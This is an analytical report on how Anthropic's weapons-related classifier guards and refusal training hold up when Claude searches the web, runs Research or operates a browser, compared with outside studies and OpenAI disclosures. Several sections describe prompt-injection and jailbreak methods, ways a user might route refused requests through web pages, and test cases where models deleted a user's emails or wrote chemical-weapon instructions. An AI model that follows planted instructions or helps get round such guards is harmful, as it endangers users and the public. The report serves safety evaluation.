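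By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for the new guards, but fixing the ones that testers reported privately had taken longer than it had hoped. In May 2025, it had estimated that it could build a replacement guard in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one to two hours, although deploying it might take days.

Anthropic had also planned to rely on offline monitoring, in which slower, more powerful classifiers look for misuse afterward. It later gave this lower priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. Such monitoring could in principle examine a whole Research session, including material a real-time guard had missed.

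### Later versions and false alarms

Anthropic has rebuilt the safeguards several times. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) compared four versions. The paper's written categories covered all four CBRN fields.

| Version | Computing cost, compared with the first | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
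| One guard for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage guard | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The main change was to judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since a passage that looks harmless alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. This took more computing power, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the production version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity while it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

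The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, which would be a nearly eightfold reduction. But their own table lists 0.073% for the earlier design, which makes the reduction just under a third. The new rate is also slightly higher than the rates for the two intermediate versions.

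The evidence that the production version is harder to defeat is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. At the earlier rate, they would have expected to find about four, and there would still be roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that the attempts were independent and equally skilled. No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the production version. Participants found none for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did.

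The average refusal rate can also be very low even when biologists are interrupted often, because most people never ask Claude about virology. In May 2025, training the guards on new attacks raised their false-alarm rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

A biology question that triggers Claude Fable 5's safeguards can make the system switch to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the August 2026 update that made these switches rarer should mainly help people with everyday health and educational questions. Switching models is less restrictive than refusing, but if the weaker model can still search the web, the user still gets whatever help the search itself provides.

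### Whether web pages pass through the guards

Anthropic has not said publicly whether pages returned by search, Research reports and browser content all pass through the guards. In its May 2025 reports and February 2026 Risk Report, it says the guards monitor "model inputs and outputs", but it does not define an input or explain how the guards treat material that Claude fetches itself.

Claude writes the Research report, so the guards presumably check it like any other answer. This would cover much of the danger of Claude retrieving hazardous material, since a page that Claude reads but never passes on doesn't help the user. However, Claude also writes search queries and may take notes while it works, and Anthropic has not explained whether the guards check these too.

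It is less clear whether the safeguards cover retrieved pages. Sharma and colleagues gave their input guard the entire input, but they published their paper two months before Claude could search the web. A guard with the same design might now examine everything Claude reads, or only what the user types. The production version that Cunningham and colleagues describe seems better suited to web material, because its probe works on the model's internal activity, which depends on everything the model has read, including any web pages.

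That argument rests on the design, and Cunningham and colleagues did not report a test with search. When they compared probes with other guards on recorded attacks, they also shortened the conversations to 20,000 tokens, or around 15,000 words. A Research session that reads dozens of pages could be much longer, so the comparison does not show how well a probe would work in one.

An agent browsing the web on a computer may work from images of the screen, and Anthropic does not describe how the guards handle those images. It has systems that check what an agent encounters for prompt injection, but a page can contain dangerous knowledge without any planted instructions.

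Blocking every conversation in which a search returns hazardous material would also prevent harmless answers. For example, a student might ask about the history of vaccines, and one search result might include a paragraph on sensitive laboratory methods. Checking what Claude writes from the page avoids this problem. This check works less well when Claude helps by choosing sources, since a short list of reliable links can be useful even if the text around them is innocuous. A user with a 2023 search engine could also have found those links, but might not have known which to trust.

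Anthropic could settle much of this without using dangerous material. It could add a harmless invented recipe to the guards' prohibited category, put the recipe on a test website, and ask Claude to find it through search, Research and the browser agent. It could then compare the results with those for a recipe pasted into the conversation to see whether web access weakens the guards.

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it listed web browsing among the abilities its models had gained and wrote that new risks had emerged with each of them. In that month's Risk Report, it did not explain how the safeguards for known weapons handle material from the web.

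### Keeping the guards consistent across products

Anthropic made two commitments in May 2025 that should apply to web products. It promised to keep testing whether its safeguards perform consistently across product surfaces, the different ways people reach a model. It also promised that the Responsible Scaling Officer would review the safeguards before it put an existing model on a new surface. If the company learned of a change that seriously weakened its case for the safeguards, the officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

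Claude for Chrome, launched three months later, looks like a new surface in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic did not commit to publishing these reviews, so outsiders cannot use the promise to find out how the safeguards treat browser content.

Anthropic gave more detail about the consistency tests in February 2026. It regularly sends identical prompts to Claude on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, then checks that the guards block the same content on each. This is a sensible way to find out if the guards are switched off on one platform. The tests do not compare conversations that use Research with ones that don't. Fixed prompts are also poorly suited to testing search, because the pages Claude finds can change from day to day.

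A guard can also work properly while the system around it fails. In the trials by Sharma and colleagues, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the guard had flagged an answer, which made it look as if one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

The unfiltered contractor chats that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 were a much larger failure of this kind. Constantin reports that a setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging on the contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, many through vendors whose screening could not have stopped the kind of attacker the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic admitted that its February Risk Report had not considered these platforms, and raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the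 August document, describes the same gap and revision.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had sent for misuse. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered real harm very unlikely, partly because most of the conversations were short, but their length is reassuring only if an attacker needs sustained guidance.

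As far as the published account shows, the incident did not involve web search. It still matters here because Anthropic was testing for consistency throughout those months and missed a surface with tens of thousands of users. The company concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist. A general promise of consistent safeguards is therefore weak evidence that they cover Research or the browser agent, unless Anthropic names the products it tested.

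### Users and models without the guards

Anthropic lets some trusted users use ASL-3 models without the guards. Vaccine developers, for example, may need answers that the guards would block. Anthropic vets these users by hand, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, protects its information and has followed the rules. It monitors how they use Claude and can switch the guards back on.

By February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions in large organisations to individual employees who can show a need, instead of to the whole organisation. Anthropic thought it unlikely but "not implausible" that an attacker would exploit an exemption, and it expected to grant more.

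Anthropic does not specify which web tools these users have. An exempt researcher with search could use Claude to find and combine sensitive papers without the guards blocking the result, which may be the purpose of the exemption. That access would also be useful to anyone who stole the researcher's credentials. The risk is smaller for Claude Gov, a version for American officials with security clearances. It also does not require the guards, but it runs on isolated government networks, so its users presumably cannot send Claude to the public web.

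Models under ASL-2 have no classifier guards of this kind. In February 2026 these included Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's major commercial models. Anthropic considers such models too limited to add much catastrophic risk even if an attacker had full access to them. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic based this judgement partly on the planning trial in which participants could use Research, so it takes some account of web access. When these models search the web, their training to refuse is the main barrier to a dangerous answer.

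## Tests of browser and computer-use agents

Claude's training to refuse also has to work when it operates a computer, where users can give it tasks as well as questions. Anthropic tests this separately from chat. The Claude 4 system card covers the use of Claude's computer control to do harm, the use of Claude to write malicious code, and the hijacking of agents by prompt injection. These tests mostly don't fill the gap about hazardous information, even though a browser agent reads web pages as it works, because Anthropic built them around fraud, surveillance and hijacking.

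### Malicious requests in the Claude 4 card

For the computer-use test, people wrote scenarios covering different areas of Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic adapted others from real abuse it had detected through monitoring. Testers looked at whether the model would carry out a harmful task, how it approached the task, and how efficiently it could take steps that would make the harm easier.

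Anthropic found that Claude engaged more deeply with nuanced scenarios than in earlier computer-use releases, and that it sometimes looked for legitimate reasons behind malicious requests. This could make dangerous knowledge easier to obtain, because many sensitive biology questions can have an innocent explanation, and a user doesn't have to invent one if the model supplies it. But Anthropic did not report whether any of the scenarios involved weapons.

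In response, Anthropic trained the models against harmful behaviour, changed Claude's computer-use instructions to emphasise appropriate use, and added monitoring. If an account breaks the rules, Anthropic can give Claude extra instructions for that account, remove the account's access to computer use, or ban the account or the whole organisation.

Anthropic published no rate for this test, so readers cannot tell how often Claude went along with malicious requests or how much the mitigations helped. The omission stands out because Anthropic did publish scores for malicious coding. Across 150 clearly prohibited tasks and 100 others that checked whether the models refused too much or too little, Opus 4 had an average safety score of 88% and Sonnet 4 had 90%. With safeguards, both came close to 100%.

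### What a score of 89% means

To test for prompt injection, Anthropic used about 600 scenarios, an expanded version of the set it had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They covered coding platforms, web browsers and everyday work such as managing email, and the attack methods included pop-ups and hidden text. The scores below are the percentages of attacks that failed.

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
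|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 88% |

Anthropic trained Claude to recognise manipulation and added detection systems that can stop it when they detect a likely injection. These safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 4 from 29% to 11%. Without them, both new models scored worse than the older one, although Opus 4's three-point shortfall could be due to chance in a test of this size.

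An agent that works all day might meet several attacks. If each independently has an 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.89ⁿ, which is about 30% for three attacks, 50% for six and 69% for ten.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If 11% of attacks always worked and the rest never did, repeating a failed attack would add no risk, but an attacker who found one that worked could use it on every user. Results Anthropic published in February 2026 fall between these cases. In a browser test with ten attempts per scenario, 6.4% of individual attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. If the attempts had been independent, about 48% of scenarios would have had at least one success. Only about 19% did, because the successes were concentrated in a minority of vulnerable scenarios.

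The formula is therefore probably more accurate for ten unrelated attacks than for ten attempts on the same page. It also gives the risk only when Claude encounters an attack. Most pages contain no planted instructions, so the risk in a day of ordinary browsing depends on how often Claude encounters them, which the test did not measure.

### Why resistance to hijacking is a separate question

Injection scores measure how well an agent protects an innocent user, so they are of little use in predicting how it would respond to a user who wants dangerous information. An agent could resist all 600 attacks and still collect hazardous material for anyone who asked, since it would be following its user's instructions. An agent that is easy to hijack might also refuse every dangerous request from its user.

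The two problems can overlap. If Claude refuses a request, the user could put the request on a web page and send Claude to read it, hoping that Claude treats it differently from a typed message. The user would then also be the attacker, and better defences against injection might help.

Some tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company, came closer to this situation. Its Agent Red Teaming benchmark includes attacks that try to make an agent produce prohibited content, such as malicious code. The Opus 4.5 card reported one set of results for attacks hidden in outside data and another that added attacks by users. Attacks succeeded more often against all the models when user attacks were included. The Opus 4.6 card left out the user attacks because Anthropic wanted to focus on third parties who hijack the user's intent. The omitted results were more relevant to cases where someone tries to extract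 dangerous information, although leaving them out fits a reasonable definition of prompt injection.

The problems could also overlap through theft. A hijacked agent with access to a biologist's email or documents might send sensitive research to an outsider. Some biologists also have exemptions from the classifier guards, so their past conversations could contain answers that Claude would not give the public. Prompt-injection scores are directly relevant to this risk, though they don't measure what Claude would tell the biologist.

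### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 cases representing 29 attack scenarios before giving it to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time at first and 11.2% after the company added new mitigations, according to its announcement of the pilot. The announcement's text describes 23.6% as the rate without mitigations, but its chart caption describes that version as having "only previous safety mitigations", so some defences may already have been in place.

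In one successful attack, an email posing as one from the user's employer said that emails had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the new mitigations, it recognised the message as a probable phishing attempt and did not delete the emails.

Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in a tab's title or in form fields that people cannot see. Their success rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts, but 5 successes in 14 attempts would give 35.7%. If there were only 14 attempts, a true success rate of nearly 20% could still have produced zero successes.

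Willison (2025) called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be a good idea to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. However, Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude asks for approval less often. By default, Claude asked more often, so users who read the requests carefully should have been safer than the figure suggests. Anthropic itself wanted the rate much closer to zero before a wider release.

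#### Which restrictions affect what Claude can read

Most of the pilot's restrictions protected users from attackers and from Claude's mistakes. The table shows how they apply when the user is the one who wants dangerous information.

| Restriction at launch | What it limits | Likely effect on a malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for individual sites | Which sites Claude can use | None, because the user grants permission |
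| Blocked sites, including financial services, adult content and pirated content | Which sites Claude can use | Small, because the named categories do not include weapons or sensitive science |
| Confirmation before publishing, buying or sharing personal data | What Claude can do | None on reading, and the user can approve the action |
| Classifiers for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data | Hijacking attempts | Uncertain, because Anthropic designed them to protect the user |

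Site permissions and blocked categories both limit what Claude can read, but only the blocked categories would restrict a user who wants it to read something dangerous. The ban on pirated content might cover sites with unauthorised copies of scientific papers, depending on how Anthropic defines the category, but it would not affect open-access journals, public databases or forums.

Anthropic has since changed the restrictions. Its help page *Using Claude in Chrome safely* still lists adult and pirated content as blocked, but Claude now asks for permission before it opens a financial site. A later version of the page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, describes an automated check that has access to the latest screenshot of what Claude is viewing. The check runs in the "Automatically approve" setting, which is the default in one version of the side panel. Such a check could in principle also look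 for hazardous material, which none of the launch restrictions was designed to do.

### How the injection tests changed

Fixed sets of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers try something new when an attack fails. Anthropic therefore tested Opus 4.5 with Shade, a tool from Gray Swan that adapts its attacks to the model. With extended thinking on, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in the computer-use test, even when Shade had 200 attempts at each goal.

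That perfect score reflected the attacker's limits as much as the model's strength. About three months later, for the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker and tested Opus 4.5 again. With the same thinking mode, 28.0% of single attempts succeeded, and 200 attempts were enough to achieve 78.6% of the attacker's goals.

Opus 4.6 did better against single attempts, which succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards and 9.7% with them. Given 200 attempts, the attacker achieved 57.1% of its goals even with safeguards. Anthropic expected lower rates in practice because Claude could always find the planted text in these simplified scenarios, and the attacker had been optimised against Claude.

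Anthropic also ran a browser test with 389 scenarios and ten attempts at each. With extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 2.06% of scenarios for Opus 4.6, 18.77% for Opus 4.5 and 54.24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In standard mode, the latest safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.6 to 0.77%, or three scenarios. The previous safeguards had let attacks through in only one scenario, but the latest ones produced a fifteenth as many false alarms in real use.

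Anthropic also changed this browser test between the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards. It originally allowed 100 attempts in each environment and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether they succeeded. For Opus 4.6, it allowed ten and used a program to check the results. Scores from the two cards are therefore not comparable, but the Opus 4.6 card includes results for older models on the new version.

More recent results come from Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which summarises the company's system cards (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows how much the tests have varied. Unless noted, the results are from tests without the additional product safeguards.

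| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | About 600 scenarios, with safeguards | 11% |
| Opus 4.5 | Original Shade attacker, computer use, extended thinking | 0% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.5, tested again | Stronger attacker, otherwise the same | 28.0% of single attempts, 78.6% of goals after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Same stronger attacker | 17.8% of single attempts, 78.6% of goals after 200 |
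| Sonnet 4.6 | One-week contest for expert attackers | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | Same contest | 0.4% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark built with government institutes | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Fable 5.1 | Shade, computer use | 0.07%, or 2 of 2,800 attempts |
| Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan benchmark built with government institutes | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Haiku 5.5 | Same benchmark as Opus 5.5 | 7.1% within 15 attempts |

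Resistance has clearly improved where Anthropic compared several models on the same test. On the benchmark used for Opus 5, for instance, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The 11% and 0.07% figures in the table come from different tests, so they don't show that attacks have become 150 times less likely to succeed since Opus 4.

Haiku 5.5 is also more vulnerable when using a computer than its average suggests. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 24.4% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, compared with 0.2% for coding. Anthropic promotes this small model for browser use, among other things. Anthropic's products add protections that these tests left out. For Claude in Chrome running Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports on its help page an attack success rate below 0.08% in internal tests that combined attack techniques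 known to work.

### Refusal rates on 112 harmful tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic began to fill the other gap in the Claude 4 card. For Opus 4.5, it expanded its malicious computer-use test to 112 tasks and published each model's refusal rate. The tasks focused on surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse, such as manipulating online ratings or traffic.

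The next table lists refusal rates from the Opus 4.5 card, the Opus 4.6 card and the Transparency Hub's October 2026 edition. Anthropic tested the models without extra mitigations.

| Model | November 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 67.0% | | |
| Haiku 4.5 | 72.3% | 77.7% | 58.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 83.0% | 86.1% | |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.4% | 88.4% | |
| Opus 4.6 | | 88.3% | |
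| Opus 5.5 | | | 79.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | | | 79.5% |
| Haiku 5.5 | | | 82.6% |
| Mythos 5.1 | | | 87.5% |

Anthropic probably changed the tasks, the tools or the grading between the two tests, although the number of tasks and the three subject areas stayed the same. Haiku 4.5's refusal rate fell by almost 19 points even though the model had not changed. The leading Opus model's drop from 88.3% to 79.5% is therefore weak evidence that Opus became less likely to refuse. Comparisons within one column are safer. Haiku 5.5 refused far more often than Haiku 4.5, and in October 2026 Opus 5.5 still failed to refuse about one harmful task in five. Anthropic's summary does not give a completion rate, so it is unclear how many of those tasks Opus 5.5 completed.

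None of the three subject areas specifically concerns weapons. The example in the Opus 4.5 card closest to hazardous retrieval is a request to find people who had posted on a forum about gambling addiction and compile their usernames for targeted marketing. The posts were already visible, and the harm would come from gathering the usernames into a list. Collecting scattered technical information about a weapon would be similar work, but a model might refuse one task and accept the other.

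Anthropic ran the tasks in an environment without an internet connection so that Claude could not actually send a threatening email or disrupt a website. This was a sensible precaution, but it limited Claude to the material the testers had provided, so the test could not show what a browser agent would find on the live web. Harmless stand-in pages in the same environment would have let Anthropic test retrieval without that risk.

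### Weapons instructions in a spreadsheet

Anthropic has reported one computer-use case that directly involved a chemical weapon. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used another AI model as an investigator to try to draw out bad behaviour. In a small pilot, it gave Opus 4.6 a simulated computer with a screen and ordinary office software. The investigator got Opus 4.6 to use a spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for producing mustard gas. In another case, Opus 4.6 helped with the accounts of a group that was strongly implied to be a violent criminal gang.

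Anthropic found some kinds of misuse in this pilot that had been absent or much rarer in text-only tests. It concluded that its standard training was probably less effective when Claude worked through a graphical interface. Browser agents can also work through a screen, so a refusal rate measured in chat may overstate how often they would refuse harmful requests.

The finding is limited evidence about web access. Anthropic described a single weapons case, gave no success rate, and did not mention a web browser or a search. The instructions may have come entirely from what the model had learned in training. Anthropic also did not say whether the classifier guards were running, so the case shows a weakness in the model's training but does not establish that a customer could have obtained the same answer.

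Weapons-related failures also appeared in the main investigations, where the investigator could give Claude simulated tools. Anthropic found rare transcripts in which Opus 4.6 gave significant help with making explosives or obtaining materials for them. Early versions of Opus 4 had been much worse. Anthropic reported that they readily took actions such as planning terrorist attacks when instructed to. The company had accidentally left out a relevant training dataset, and it believed that restoring it and making other changes had largely fixed the problem before release.

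Opus 4.5 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 in the graphical pilot. It had refused 88% of the 112 harmful computer tasks, so a high refusal rate for fraud and surveillance did not guarantee that Anthropic's training would work for other tasks on the same kind of computer.

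## Outside studies, other developers' disclosures and records of real use

Researchers outside Anthropic have given models the same harmful requests with and without web access, a comparison missing from Anthropic's system cards. Their experiments mostly measure whether the model refuses less often, not whether its answers would help a novice more. They also rely heavily on small open models, which anyone can download and run, and only one of the three main comparisons includes Claude.

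### Refusals with and without the web

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, first without tools, then with a Wikipedia search tool, then with open-web search tools. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) left out the search step and told each model which real web page to read. *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source counterparts to Claude's Research feature.

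| | Yu and colleagues | Nawal and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four open models, GPT-4o-mini | Eight open models, plus six closed ones in a smaller comparison | Mainly open models, plus GPT-5.4 |
| Harmful requests | Two public sets | 320, paired with 1,405 web pages | Public sets of 313, 100 and 789 |
| Grading | A language model, with human checks on samples of 50 | GPT-4o on a scale of 1 to 5, with human checks on 400 answers | A search for refusal phrases, and language models as judges |
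| Model alone | 97% refused | 28.7% harmful | 7% without a refusal phrase |
| With retrieval | 80% refused with Wikipedia, 78% or 83% with the open web | 47.1% harmful | 49% without a refusal phrase |
| Claude | No | Yes, among the closed models | No |

Yu and colleagues' figures are averages across their five models on one of the two sets. On the other set, refusals fell from 84% to 63% with Wikipedia and to about 60% with the open web. Chen and colleagues' figures come from one open model, QwQ-32B, on the set of 313.

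Refusals fell about as much when the models searched Wikipedia as when they searched the open web. Wikipedia has far less dangerous material than the web as a whole, so the drop probably had more to do with searching itself than with what the models found.

Yu and colleagues also tried reminding the models to consider safety before they searched and before they answered. On the harmful requests, reminders raised the refusal rate in 24 of 30 comparisons, but restored it to the level of the model without retrieval in only one. These results are more encouraging than the researchers' conclusion that such reminders fail.

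### Whether the danger comes from the page or the model

Nawal and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. The eight open models they tested averaged 1.80 without fetching a page and 2.66 when they fetched one relevant to the request. Irrelevant pages made almost no difference (1.72). Pages that directly supported the harmful request had the largest effect (2.91), but even pages that warned against it raised the average to 2.25. One model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's guide to evacuating a building.

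The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page, so they must have come from the model's training. Nawal and colleagues think that reading about a dangerous subject activates related knowledge the model already has. If they are right, removing dangerous pages from search results would leave much of the problem unsolved.

The timing of the harmful request also mattered. The average fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the model received it after fetching the page for a harmless reason. A model seems less likely to refuse a request it has already started work on.

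Chen and colleagues came closest to isolating web search from the other parts of a research agent. They began with QwQ-32B alone, added the parts one at a time, and used a language model to judge how often each version failed to refuse.

| Setup | Did not refuse | Depth of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% | 0.01 |
| With a research role, such as planner | 16% | 1.70 |
| With a role and web access | 19% | 1.99 |
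| With a role, web access and long examples | 23% | 1.96 |
| Complete research agent | 42% | 2.31 |

Adding web access raised the failure rate by only 3 percentage points, about nine of the 313 requests, which could easily be chance. Giving the model a role and splitting the work into steps had larger effects. When Chen and colleagues removed web access from the complete agent, it refused about as often as before, but the depth score fell from 2.31 to 1.71. Search therefore seems to have made the reports deeper without making the model much less likely to refuse.

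That distinction is useful for Claude because training a model to refuse and limiting what it can find address different parts of the problem. However, the breakdown covers one open model and requests about many kinds of harm. The depth score also needs caution, because GPT-5.4 scored 1.69 when it answered alone, even though the judge found that it had refused every request.

The grading method can reverse a result. On 789 medical and scientific requests, one model's share of answers without a refusal phrase fell from 41% to 38% when it became a research agent, while the share the judge counted as failures to refuse rose from 5% to 67%. For another model, the share without a refusal phrase rose from 34% to 81%, but the judge's figure rose only from 1% to 5%. The two methods can disagree because a polite evasion may contain no standard refusal phrase, and a harmful report may include a warning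 that looks like one.

Only a small part of this evidence concerns weapons. Nawal and colleagues used 320 requests, of which 42 were about chemistry or biology. The rises they published for other subjects imply that the average score on these 42 rose by between 0.40 and 0.83 points, compared with 1.50 points for cybercrime.

Developers may be able to reduce the effect through training. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a method that rewards small search agents for safe queries and penalises unsafe ones. Agents trained this way gave over 90% fewer harmful answers than an agent trained only to be useful, and were about as accurate on ordinary questions.

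*SafeSearch* (2025), an unrelated paper with the same title by Dong and colleagues, measured how often unreliable pages misled search agents. A simple search system was misled 90.5% of the time. A deep research system using the same model was misled less often, 57.4% of the time, largely because it ran more searches and could compare sources. Cross-checking helps ordinary users, but it would also give someone with bad intentions a more reliable report.

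### The result for Claude

Nawal and colleagues tested a Claude Sonnet model alongside five other closed models. Without retrieval, Claude averaged 1.00, the lowest possible score, which means it refused every request. Pages that warned against the harmful request raised its average by 0.07 points. That rise could reflect full compliance with fewer than 2% of the requests, or slightly softer refusals of about 7%. The same pages raised the average by 0.61 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.45 for the open models.

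Less reassuringly, they also found that Claude scored 0.26 points higher when it fetched a page while answering the harmful request than when it had fetched the page beforehand. The minimum score is 1, so Claude must have averaged at least 1.26 in the first case. That is higher than 1.07, perhaps because the pages were more favourable to the request or because the two calculations cover different requests.

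Claude's behavior was therefore much harder to change than that of the small open models, but retrieval still had an effect. The rise from 28.7% to 47.1% can't be assumed to apply to Claude, and the 1.00 came from a test without the web, so it doesn't measure how Claude behaves with web access.

### Filtering pages and web addresses

Nawal and colleagues also tested whether a safety classifier could catch the problem. They gave Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta, different parts of the exchange.

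Given only the page, the classifier flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly supported a harmful request. Given the page and the request together, it flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages replaced the harmful request, it caught only 35.0%, which shows that it was reacting mainly to the user's wording.

Anthropic built its classifier guards for a much narrower subject, so they may do better. The experiment still shows which case to test, a user asking for an innocent-sounding summary of dangerous material. Anthropic has not published equivalent figures for its guards.

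According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company and its outside search provider filter search results by blocking web addresses with illegal content or content that breaks the company's rules. The report gives child sexual abuse material as an example, and its overview has no figures for weapons. Blocking addresses is better suited to material that is illegal wherever it appears than to legitimate scientific papers, which become hazardous only when someone selects and combines them for a harmful purpose.

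### What OpenAI's product cards add

Anthropic reports its weapons-related tests in system cards for its models, and it announced web search, Research and Claude for Chrome in separate product posts. OpenAI published system cards for two similar products. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a tool that researches questions online using an early version of the o3 model optimised for web browsing. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that combines deep research with a remote browser, a terminal and connections to the user's files.

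| | Claude 4 card | Deep research card | ChatGPT agent card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Subject | Two models | A research product | A research and browser product |
| Weapons classification | ASL-3 for Opus 4, as a precaution | Medium for CBRN | High for biology and chemistry, as a precaution |

One advantage of a product card is that a developer can write it when the tools change. The original card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, could not have covered web search or Research, which Anthropic added within two months.

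A product card also lists the tools its risk rating covers. OpenAI rated deep research as a browsing system and listed privacy, prompt injection and code execution among the risks it examined. Readers of the Claude 4 card must infer from scattered remarks which tests included search.

But a rating for the whole product doesn't measure how much each tool contributes. The medium rating for deep research covers the model and its browsing together. Comparing that rating with the agent's high one doesn't measure the effect of a browser either, because OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, between the two cards. The old version rated all CBRN risks together, while the new one has a category for biology and chemistry.

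o3 is a closer comparison because it belongs to the same family of models as the agent. OpenAI judged under the new framework that o3 did not reach the high threshold in any category. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the agent answered 4 of 10 questions correctly on a difficult biology test, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. With only ten questions, a score of 4 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the card, concluded that the agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3.

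Even a larger gap would not show how much the browser contributed, because the agent had a new model as well as new tools. OpenAI's next decision also suggests that the tools were not the only reason for the agent's high classification. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave the same classification to gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model, and compared the decision to the one for the agent.

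OpenAI's explanation for its safeguards on ChatGPT agent closely resembles Anthropic's for Opus 4. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company lacks "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies turned on stronger safeguards before they had settled that question. OpenAI also used outside testers, and AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* names SecureBio, which had also advised Anthropic.

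Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, addressed the objection that models only provide information people could find through search. This objection is harder to test with a research agent, because the information in a good answer may well be on a public page. A test would then have to establish whether a novice would have found the page, trusted it and understood how to use it. Anthropic's planning trial was small, but it measured what people could achieve with a research tool, which a product rating alone cannot show.

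The best disclosure would combine the two companies' approaches in a product card that reports the same model's results with each tool on and off. Anthropic has continued to classify models, and it treats Claude Haiku 5.5, which it promotes for browser use, as meeting the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It relied on automated tests, without expert or participant trials, because Haiku was less capable than its leading models.

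### What Anthropic has reported about real misuse

Anthropic's threat intelligence reports describe what some people have done with Claude, while tests can only suggest what people might do. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, August 2025) highlighted cases of extortion, fraudulent employment and ransomware.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes biology among its seven areas of harm. It describes five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that users got around regional access controls and tried to disguise the purpose of their research. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic responded by banning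 accounts and strengthening its safeguards.

These facts do not establish that anyone was trying to build a weapon or that anyone obtained weapons-related information through web search, Research or a browser agent. Anthropic wrote in the report that it could not determine whether the research was legitimate and had chosen to be cautious, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The same research can lead to a vaccine or help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

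Because the newspaper describes the users as scientists, the cases are more relevant to concerns about skilled teams than to CBRN-3. Scientists already know how to search the literature and judge a paper, so a research tool may mainly save them time. A novice could gain more from it but might also be less able to notice its mistakes.

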